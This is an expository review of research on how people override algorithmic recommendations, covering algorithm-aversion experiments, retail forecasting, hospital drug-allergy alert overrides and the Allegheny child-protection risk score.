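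### After people have seen the model err

Participants in the first two studies chose before they had any experience of the model, while algorithm aversion sets in after people have seen mistakes. The third study therefore had two rounds of 10 student forecasts, with 818 participants from Mechanical Turk:

1. The researchers assigned each person to a method: using the model unchanged, adjusting it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting it freely.
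2. The person completed 10 forecasts and rated the method.
3. The person learned the average error of those forecasts and the bonus they had earned.
4. The person chose a method for 10 more forecasts. The options were the model unchanged, their own judgement alone, and one form of adjustment, either limited or free.

People who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, and those who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. But participants who adjusted freely made larger errors in that round than those who had to accept the model's forecasts, and earned slightly less ($0.18 on average against $0.19).

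Despite having seen the errors, more than 80% of people in every group chose to use the model in some way in the second round. Most wanted to combine it with their own judgement. The results differed by method:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) | Average distance from the model (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 18.2 | 0 |
| Model adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
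| Model adjusted freely | 20.3 | 7.7 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.5 | 14.7 |

The small advantage of limited adjustment over the unchanged model could be due to chance, so the table gives no good evidence that participants improved the forecasts. The advantage of limited over free adjustment is more reliable. The rows are hard to compare directly because people chose their own methods, but the researchers randomly offered participants either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

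Being able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round also made people more willing to use the model unchanged later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the experience improved people's opinion of the model relative to themselves. They also note that the comparison is weakened because people who had to use the model unchanged in the first round made no forecasts of their own, so they got no feedback on how badly they might do without it.

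The earlier version of the paper also reports that when people learned their average error, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who had been unable to change the forecasts. This group's results were, if anything, slightly better than the others'. Dietvorst and colleagues present the difference in reactions as greater tolerance of error among people who could adjust the forecasts. Such tolerance helps when the model is better than its users, as it was throughout these experiments, but it would lead people to trust a poor model too much. An experiment with a model worse than its users would show whether permission to adjust makes them slower to abandon it.

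None of these adjustments changed the model, so a participant who raised the forecasts for ten similar students would have had to raise the forecast for the eleventh too.

### Control over the model instead of the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the first study with a different task and asked whether understanding the model could replace being able to change its output. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model was off by 80 on average. Some participants had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or reject them, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. About half of each group also saw charts showing how each factor, such as temperature,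 affected the prediction.

People were again significantly more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. The charts raised use only modestly, and chance could explain the difference. Only the 180 participants in the first two groups had to choose whether to use the model, and a sample of that size can easily miss a modest effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence that allowing adjustments increases use of the model than that explanations don't. Bohlen and colleagues also had participants type a summary of their rule, so their replication can't show whether doing so affects the choice.

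Sixty-eight participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that access to the predictions helps people find and correct the model's shortcomings. Luck could also explain the result. At most 188 participants could submit an adjusted version of the model's predictions, and if all of them had made small random changes, a good number would still have beaten the model over only 20 predictions. Checking whether the same people beat the model again on a second set would separate skill from luck.

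Adjusting an output changes only that forecast, while changing the model affects every forecast it makes. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared these two kinds of control. They call the first "outcome control", which lets people influence how the model's predictions are used in the decision. The second, "process control", lets people influence how the model is built. Participants in their study could choose the factors it used or the type of algorithm that developers would train.

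They only partly replicated the original finding on outcome control. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the factors did not, and people with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop paper on the same experiments, discusses the difficulty of replicating such studies with online workers. The researchers recruited theirs on Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

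Combining the two kinds of control brought no extra benefit, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' idea that people want some control but care little about how much. However, letting people change the factors gave them control without making them more willing to use the model, which is inconsistent with that idea. Designers therefore cannot assume that every kind of control will reduce aversion.

Some control over the model may still save work later. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. It also reports that people do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. Forecasters may therefore use their judgement better by ruling out bad models than by correcting hundreds of individual forecasts. However,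 fewer adjustments are an improvement only if the forecasts stay as accurate.

Control can also be an illusion. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, had 181 people play the part of a team leader filling a job. Each participant rated three applicants, saw a recommendation from a fictional AI system called TalentMatchPro after each first rating, and gave a final rating. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

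weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

If a participant first rates an applicant at 40, the AI recommends 80 and the participant settles on 50, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means that the participant adopted its rating completely. There were four groups:

| What the researchers told participants | Average weight of advice |
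|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation | 0.06 |
| The AI made it, using priorities that the participant could set | 0.30 |
| A colleague made it with the AI's help | 0.25 |
| The AI made it, and an experienced colleague had checked it | 0.33 |

After Zysk and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons, only the group with the colleague's check differed significantly from the first group (p = 0.011, against a cut-off of 0.0125). The averages for that group and the group that could set priorities were almost the same, so this does not show that a check works better. The degrees of freedom reported for the main statistical test, which depend on the sample size, imply 187 participants instead of 181. Because the result for the colleague's check is so close to the cut-off, a small error in the analysis could change the conclusion.

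There was no colleague, and the researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the priorities had no effect on them. Participants in the bird-naming experiment by Gomez and colleagues also had no real influence over the AI's output. Zysk and colleagues suggest that this lack of influence may have weakened the effect of setting priorities. But a person who sees only three recommendations has little chance of noticing that a setting does nothing. Users of real hiring software could check by changing a priority and running the same applicant again.

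The experiment had no correct ratings, so a higher weight of advice shows that people relied more on the algorithm but not that they made better hiring decisions. Much research on algorithm aversion has the same limitation, because it treats greater use as the goal. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a small average effect (0.23). Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best (g = 0.55), and the researchers recommend further tests of measures such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Such a message could also increase the use of a bad algorithm.

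### Planners and merchants

The student experiments gave participants no information that the model lacked. Participants could weigh the nine facts differently, but they did not know, for example, whether a student had been ill on the day of the test. Sales planners often do have information that the model lacks, such as a promotion a customer has told them about or the closure of a competitor's factory.

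Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos (2009) studied experts who adjusted algorithms' forecasts in supply-chain companies. According to Dietvorst and colleagues' summary, large adjustments reduced forecasting error, while small ones brought no benefit. Fildes and colleagues also found that lowering a forecast improved it more often than raising it did, which they took as a sign that planners tend to be too optimistic.

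The limits that worked in the laboratory could therefore do harm in a firm. If an algorithm forecasts sales of 1,000 bottles of sunscreen, a planner who knows about a half-price promotion might expect 1,800. A 10% limit lets the planner enter no more than 1,100, so the forecast leaves out most of the useful information. The same limit lets the planner change 1,000 to 1,030 on a hunch, the kind of adjustment that did not help in the companies Fildes and colleagues studied.

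Dietvorst and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest that firms whose forecasters have important information of their own might let them change some of the forecasts by any amount, so that they save their changes for the cases that need them. This rule did not improve accuracy in the airline experiment, where participants had no such information. Another option, which none of these studies tested, is to require a reason for every change. This may discourage people from acting on a hunch, while a planner who knows about a promotion can say so in a few words.

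A firm can judge an adjusted forecast fairly easily by comparing both the original number and the planner's number with actual sales. Stock decisions are harder to judge. If a merchant overrides a recommendation to stop selling a product, the firm sees the profit from keeping it but not the profit it would have made by following the advice. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) dealt with this by running a field experiment at a retailer, and found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool reduced profit on average. Some overrides may still have raised profit, but not by enough to make up for those that lowered it.

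Explaining a recommendation may not make staff more willing to accept it. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands. The participants were employees who decide how many items to send to which shops and when. Some received recommendations from an algorithm they could understand, and others from one they could not. Employees were less averse to the algorithm they could not understand. One possible reason is that people who can see how an algorithm reached its answer can also find a step to disagree with.

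### Building overrides into the algorithm

A planner who corrects the same forecast every month is doing work that the software could learn to do. Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a way for it to learn from such corrections in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retail company. An algorithm there tells workers how to pack each order and which box to use. It tries to fill the boxes tightly, but workers sometimes depart from the instructions and switch to a larger box. The experiment had four steps:

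1. The researchers studied past orders to find out when workers had departed from the algorithm's instructions.
2. They used machine learning to predict which new orders would lead a worker to switch to a larger box.
3. They built these predictions into a new version of the algorithm, which changed its instructions for those orders in advance.
4. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version and compared the results.

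For the orders that the new version targeted, workers switched to larger boxes less often and packed faster.

The algorithm learned from these overrides and could then change its instructions, even for workers who had never overridden anything. Workers did not have to report a problem or fill in a form, because the system treated their ordinary behaviour as feedback.

The fall in switching is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because an algorithm can reduce overrides by recommending whatever people would have done anyway, including their mistakes. The shorter packing times are better evidence, since they measure the work itself, not just whether people followed the instructions. But larger boxes use more cardboard and van space, which a firm would need to weigh against the time saved.

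Workers can also make the same override for different reasons. One may find that the goods do not fit, perhaps because the computer has the wrong measurements. Another may be able to follow the instructions but find the packing too fiddly. Changing the box in advance deals with both problems, but if the measurements are wrong, it would be better to correct them, which would also help with every other order containing that product.

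Participants' changes often made the student forecasts worse, so a model trained to predict those changes would have copied their errors. But a forecast's developer eventually finds out what happened and can check which kinds of adjustment helped before changing the model. Fildes and colleagues' results suggest that planners' large corrections would be more useful for improving a sales model than their small ones, and downward corrections more useful than upward ones.

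## Drug-allergy alerts that doctors override again and again

Hospital software that warns doctors about drug allergies often doesn't adjust to their overrides, unlike Alibaba's packing algorithm, whose instructions changed after researchers studied when workers departed from them. A doctor can override a warning on Monday, give the drug without any trouble, and get the same warning about the same patient on Thursday.

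### How an allergy alert fires

A patient's electronic health record includes a list of allergies, usually with the reaction each drug caused. The reaction may be itching or a rash, or it may be anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the list. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe three kinds of match at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital:

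- Exact drug: the doctor orders penicillin, and the list contains penicillin.
- Same class: the doctor orders codeine, and the list contains morphine. Both are opioids.
- Possible cross-reaction: the doctor orders furosemide, a diuretic, and the list contains the antibiotic Bactrim. The drugs belong to different classes, but the hospital's drug database puts them in the same allergen group.

Any of these matches triggers an alert that halts the order. The doctor can accept the alert or override it by choosing a reason from a menu.

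Allergy alerts mostly follow fixed rules, not learned models. Software suppliers and hospital pharmacists write the rules, which change only when somebody edits them. The alerts are still relevant to AI because researchers are now using machine learning to decide which ones doctors should see, and past overrides are an obvious source of training data. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype called HELIOT, which considers notes on past reactions and drugs the patient has tolerated. It was more accurate than conventional rules, but this was shown only on made-up patients. Researchers need to know what an override means before they can train such a system on real ones.

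### A year of alerts in Alabama

Masud and colleagues analysed the 101,492 allergy alerts that the Alabama hospital's software showed to prescribers in 2023. They concerned 9,111 patients, an average of 11 alerts each. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts and accepted 1,074. More than half involved opioids.

Only 9.7% of the alerts came from an exact match. The rest warned about a drug that was not on the patient's list but was related to one that was. (The paper defines its labels for the other two kinds of match one way in the text and the opposite way under a table, so it is unclear which kind made up 66% of alerts and which 25%.)

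The researchers then checked whether the patient had received the drug before:

| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had received the drug before | 71,357 | 70% |
| Of these, received it after the allergy was recorded | 52,776 | 52% |
| No record of an earlier dose | 30,135 | 30% |

For the cases in the middle row, Masud and colleagues infer that someone had already overridden an alert about the same drug for the same patient, but that override applied only to the order being placed at the time.

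Masud and colleagues argue for suppressing alerts on this basis. If a patient with a recorded morphine allergy has since taken codeine safely, a warning about codeine is a false alarm, and false alarms may lead doctors to miss the warnings that matter. They conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

The lower figure has better support. It excludes about 18,600 alerts for patients who had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded. For some of these patients, the earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction, and suppressing the alert because of that dose would remove a warning they need.

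Even the 52% depends on the assumption that patients tolerated the drug. The records show only that they received it, and a reaction may have been delayed, mild or unrecorded. Some patients may have received the drug under a desensitisation protocol, a supervised procedure for people with a known allergy, which is little evidence that they would tolerate an ordinary dose. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in people who have tolerated them before. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describe a patient who developed a rash after a doctor overrode a vancomycin alert on the grounds that the patient had taken the drug without an allergic reaction.

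Masud and colleagues propose some safeguards. Software could look for orders of antihistamines, which might mean a patient had reacted, and a language model could search the clinical notes for reactions after earlier doses. The hospital could also exclude drugs like vancomycin from suppression.

The other caution is that doctors may override alerts out of habit. Masud and colleagues suggest that prescribers usually knew the patient had tolerated the drug. If that was why they overrode the alerts, they should have done so less often for patients with no record of an earlier dose. But the override rate was 98.8% for patients with no such record and 98.9% for the others. It was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some patients with no record will have had the drug at another hospital, which would narrow the gap, but figures this close suggest little case-by-case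 judgement. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

The argument for suppressing these alerts therefore depends on the records of earlier doses, and the overrides add little to it. The overrides would also make poor training data, because a model that always predicted an override would be right in 98.9% of these cases without learning anything about allergies.

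### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they stop responding. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert works when it is new but loses its effect as people get used to it.

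The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. For general reminders, such as those about vaccines, the results were consistent with overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not show the steady decline that desensitisation would predict.

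Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug allergies and drug interactions, so acceptance could not fall much further. Nearly a third of these alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year.

If overload is the main cause, hospitals should remove repeated alerts, and redesigning old ones to look new will not help much. But the repeats may partly result from clinicians ignoring reminders, because a reminder that a clinician doesn't act on appears again at the next visit. An experiment that removed repeats for some clinicians and not others would show whether repeats cause clinicians to ignore reminders.

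### When an override is not a rejection

In the Alabama data, an override means that the doctor went ahead with the order. Other alerts prompt the doctor to do something new, and a doctor who overrides one of these may only be postponing it.

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert was part of a randomised trial in 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor in the alert group opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, with the order already filled in. The doctor had to accept the alert, give a reason for overriding it, or defer it by choosing "remind me next visit". In the comparison group, the software recorded when the alert would have fired but showed the doctor nothing.

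The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6%. Even when they accepted an order, they often did not sign it. For example, they signed about a third of the blood tests they had accepted.

In the alert group, 49.9% of patients received treatment or tests that matched the advice, compared with 34.6% of patients in usual care. Blood pressure also improved more in the alert group. Because the trial was randomised, the alert probably caused the difference, even though it looked like a failure in its log and doctors placed many of the matching orders elsewhere in the software.

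The doctors' reasons help explain this. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are sensible steps before prescribing, and the alert appeared before the visit had properly begun. One doctor used the comment box to ask, in capital letters, for the removal of an alert that stopped them from starting a visit.

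A deferral lasts only until the next visit, when the same alert returns. Doctors deferred again in about 10% of cases. Deferring did not require a reason, so some may have used it as the quickest way to get past the alert. But it may not save much time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert about smoking took health workers as long as completing it, partly because the postponed alert appeared again.

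A log entry showing that a physician accepted an alert can be just as misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians who had apparently accepted a medication alert later prescribed the same drug. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

Overridden allergy alerts may also help patients in ways that go unseen, but the kidney trial does not show this. In Alabama, doctors chose a reason that promised precautions for 58% of overrides, so some may have watched the patient more closely because of the alert. But they may equally have picked the first reason on the menu, and Masud and colleagues did not check what the doctors did next.

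### How often overrides are appropriate

To find out whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to compare it with the patient's chart and with clinical guidelines. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which did this. The share judged appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
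|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0–84% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 12–87.5% |

The allergy row covers the studies that reported allergy alerts separately. The review's abstract gives a lower bound of 63.4%, which does not match any of those studies.

These figures suggest that most allergy alerts are false alarms, but they aren't evidence that doctors can spot the real ones. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right 90% of the time if 90% of the alerts were useless. A fair test would also measure how often doctors accept correct alerts.

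Overrides of allergy alerts were less often appropriate in Saudi Arabia than in the studies in the review. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh where doctors had overridden 95.2% of 4.4 million medication alerts of all kinds. Two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The figure was 62% for allergy alerts and 43% for a separate category of new drug allergies, the lowest of any type. Each of the two allergy figures is based on 37 alerts. Even so, the margin of error around the 62% runs from roughly 46% to 76%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the studies in the review. The pharmacists may have applied stricter criteria, or the alerts may have been better targeted.

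Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues that counted potential and definite adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medication. For allergy alerts, there were 11.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 0.6 per 100 appropriate ones. Even a small share of inappropriate overrides can therefore matter a lot when the total is large. If 95% of the overrides in Alabama were appropriate, the other 5% would still be about 5,000 a year.

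### Alerts that doctors cannot simply dismiss

One response is to make alerts harder to bypass. Designers use "soft stop" for alerts that a doctor can dismiss. They use "hard stop" both for alerts that block the order completely and for alerts that, like the kidney alert, only force the doctor to respond before continuing. A review by Luri and colleagues found that 13 of 14 hospital allergy systems let users override the alert.

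Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, compared three levels of alert at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 for problems such as a wrong dose:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
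| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The jump from the first row to the second is striking because writing a reason takes little effort. But the hospital chose a level for each kind of problem, and it put most queries about whether a drug suited the diagnosis at the reminder level. Doctors might have ignored those queries at any level. The study also did not measure whether patients came to less harm, and a prescription that the software stops is not always dangerous.

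Forcing doctors to respond to an alert can cause new errors. In the kidney trial, Samal and colleagues found four patients whose doctors had apparently ordered a drug by mistake through the alert. One of the patients noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it.

Making every allergy alert block the order would be far worse. In Alabama, it would have stopped about 100,000 orders in a year, more than half of them for opioids. Poly and colleagues recommend soft stops, which doctors can override, for allergy alerts. They recommend hard stops, which doctors can't override, for alerts about drug interactions, kidney problems and older patients, where doctors' overrides were more often inappropriate.

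Another approach is to block only the most dangerous allergy matches. Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, describe a system that a Saudi government healthcare network built after a patient came to harm. The prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse had all bypassed the same allergy alert. The new procedure works like this:

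1. The software checks whether the ordered drug exactly matches a recorded allergy and whether the recorded reaction is on a list of severe ones, such as anaphylaxis or a blistering rash.
2. If both are true, the prescriber must cancel the order or ask a second prescriber to co-sign it.
3. The second prescriber approves or rejects the order.
4. If the order goes ahead, the software automatically adds an order for an emergency kit to treat anaphylaxis.

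The designers debated including related drugs and voted against it. Many patients who are allergic to penicillin can safely take a related antibiotic, for example, and blocking it might push doctors towards a less suitable drug. In Alabama, exact matches caused fewer than one alert in ten, so the same rule would leave the rest unchanged.

Requiring a co-signature lets a doctor use a dangerous drug when there is no alternative, but prevents one tired person from overriding the alert alone. It could become a formality if colleagues approve each other's requests without checking them. The network planned to monitor cancellations, approvals and clinical consequences for two years, but the 2024 paper gives no results.

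### Using overrides to repair the alerts

The simplest way to make an override last is to let the doctor snooze the alert for that patient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) propose this for alerts about common painkillers such as ibuprofen. These alerts fire for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down, which raises the risk of side effects.

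Doctors accepted 62.6% of the 2,361 alerts, a much higher share than in Alabama. They accepted 96.1% when the patient had no earlier prescription for one of these drugs, 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and only 25.1% when it was more recent. Massmann and colleagues suggest that doctors might snooze the alert for a year, or that the software could suppress it automatically for patients with a recent prescription.

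Because doctors responded so differently to new and repeated prescriptions, their overrides look more like real decisions than those in Alabama. But a decision to continue a drug can still be wrong, and these painkillers are most likely to cause internal bleeding during long-term use at high doses, which is when a snooze would silence the alert. Neither Massmann and colleagues nor Masud and colleagues tested suppression, so their figures show how many alerts might disappear but not what would happen to patients. A trial would need to count reactions among patients whose alerts were suppressed and check whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

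A less drastic change would be to show the warning beside the order without interrupting the doctor, or to keep the interruption and add that the patient has received the drug since the allergy was recorded. A hospital could go further and correct the allergy list itself, which would change the alerts for every doctor who treats the patient. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* treats whether software may make this correction as a question of governance as much as technology. How long any such correction should last depends on what could change, such as the patient's kidney function.

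Hospitals also have practical reasons to leave alerts unchanged. Masud and colleagues mention fear of legal liability if a patient is harmed after the hospital disables an alert. They add that commercial record systems can filter allergy alerts by reaction type and severity, but not by whether the patient has tolerated the drug.

Overrides can also point to alerts that are faulty for everyone. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic for *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. They excluded alerts about drug allergies and interactions. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty experts then examined why people overrode the worst ones. For example, an alert about suicidal thoughts fired because of old diagnoses such as depression instead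 of the reason for the current admission. Other alerts existed to meet regulations, so the hospital could not simply switch them off.

Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients became much more frequent in April 2023. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert no longer suited the way staff worked, although its logic contained no error. The team could identify the problem alert by counting overrides, but had to interview people to find the cause.

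Doctors' comments can sometimes explain why they override an alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, cite an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors kept commenting that the patient was already on insulin, and an investigation found that the alert's logic missed some earlier doses. But the number of comments makes them difficult to review. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year.

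Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. GPT-4 and two physicians each wrote a summary for every alert, and five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. GPT-4's summaries were more complete than the physicians' (3.4 against 2.7) and about as clear and accurate. The experts also rated them slightly more useful (4.0 against 3.9), but that difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance. With a completeness score of 3.4, GPT-4's summaries may still have missed some problems. The study did not test whether using the summaries helped anyone fix an alert faster or better.

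A summary also needs meaningful comments. In the Riyadh hospitals, doctors chose no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides included free text, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Liu and colleagues removed single characters and empty comments before they began, but cleaning can't recover reasons that doctors never gave. Even in Alabama, where doctors did choose reasons, they reported that the allergy information was wrong in only 469 of about 100,000 overrides, although that reason would most directly help to correct the record.

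Requiring doctors to give a reason for each override may therefore produce more text without more information. Shorter menus with specific options might help, and so might showing doctors that somebody reads their answers. A hospital could also ask for reasons only on the few alerts it is reviewing.

Overrides reveal only alerts that fire when they should not. The Shanghai software had the opposite fault, failing to flag wrong doses of a nasal spray for children. The ordering screen filled in two sprays by default, meaning two in each nostril, an adult dose. The checking software treated the number as the total for both nostrils, which is right for a child aged 3 to 11, so it raised no alert when a doctor left the default in place. It flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the spray until pharmacists found the mismatch and changed the rule in April 2024. In May it flagged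 3,022. Over the year, about 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray did not go through, so doctors mostly heeded this alert once it worked.

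## Risk scores in child protection and bail decisions

Child protection agencies and criminal courts both use risk scores, and in both, the official's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court, whereas a doctor who overrides an allergy alert and gives the drug can see how the patient reacts.

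### What the call screener sees

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports concerns about a child, a call screener considers whether the county should investigate the family. State law requires an investigation of every abuse report, so the screener's discretion mainly covers reports of neglect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the steps:

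1. The screener reviews the allegations and the county's records on the people in the household, such as earlier reports and arrests.
2. The screener runs the tool. It uses the county's records to estimate, for each child, the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years.
3. The screen shows a score from 1 to 20 for the child at highest risk, or a label instead of a number.
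4. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

The label matters because it comes with a default decision:

| What the tool calculates | What the screener sees | Default | Going against the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate | Needs a supervisor's explicit approval |
| A low score and no young children | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate | Needs no special approval |
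| Anything else | The score | None | – |

Allegheny County has changed the cut-offs for the low-risk label over time. In the version its Department of Human Services describes (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the score must be 12 or lower and every child must be at least 7 years old.

These rules make it harder to leave a high-risk family alone than to investigate a low-risk one. Officials still override the high-risk default often. They followed it in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The department's 2024 paper cites interviews in which some screeners reported feeling pressure to follow the tool, or reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The override rate might therefore be higher if disagreeing were easier.

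The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. According to a report published by the Pulitzer Center, families and their lawyers are not allowed to know it either, so they have little basis for contesting it.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to examine how they treat risk scores. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and ignored its present circumstances, and they rarely changed their decision. These are real weaknesses of a score built on old records, but they apply to every family, so they do not help a caseworker work out which scores are wrong.

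### A period of wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny's software let researchers test whether screeners followed wrong scores. After the launch, some database queries returned zeros instead of information about a family, and the tool calculated scores from these faulty inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each screener saw with the score the model would have produced from the correct data.

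If screeners followed the tool, two families with the same displayed score would be equally likely to face an investigation, even if their corrected scores differed. The fault accidentally gave trained screeners false scores about real children while they were making real decisions, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose.

The analysis covered 11,802 reports. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

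Screeners were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They sent 66% of all reports labeled high-risk for investigation, and 57% of those labeled high-risk by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners adjusted for overestimates.

This does not look like strong automation bias, but it doesn't prove that screeners spotted the errors. They had listened to the caller and could look up the correct records, and both would have pointed towards the corrected score. A screener who ignored the score shown entirely would therefore have produced much the same pattern.

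De-Arteaga and colleagues have evidence that the tool influenced decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the rate for reports with a high corrected score rose from 58% to 71%. However, the rate was about the same for those whose displayed score was far too low. The displayed score can hardly have caused the increase for those reports, so something else may have changed as well.

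The study has other limits:

- The corrected score is still only a prediction. The fault shows how screeners responded to a calculation error, but not whether they can tell when a properly calculated score is wrong about a family.
- Most of the errors were small, and they did not occur at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only of a family that has something on record.
- The screeners had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to do without it.

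### Whether overrides narrow racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the screeners' overrides made investigations more or less equal between Black and white children. They compared the county's actual decisions with those it would have made by following the tool every time. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis. The table gives the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

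| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the disparity that the tool would have produced by itself. But the gap was hardly smaller than before workers had the tool, so the overrides mostly kept the tool from widening it.

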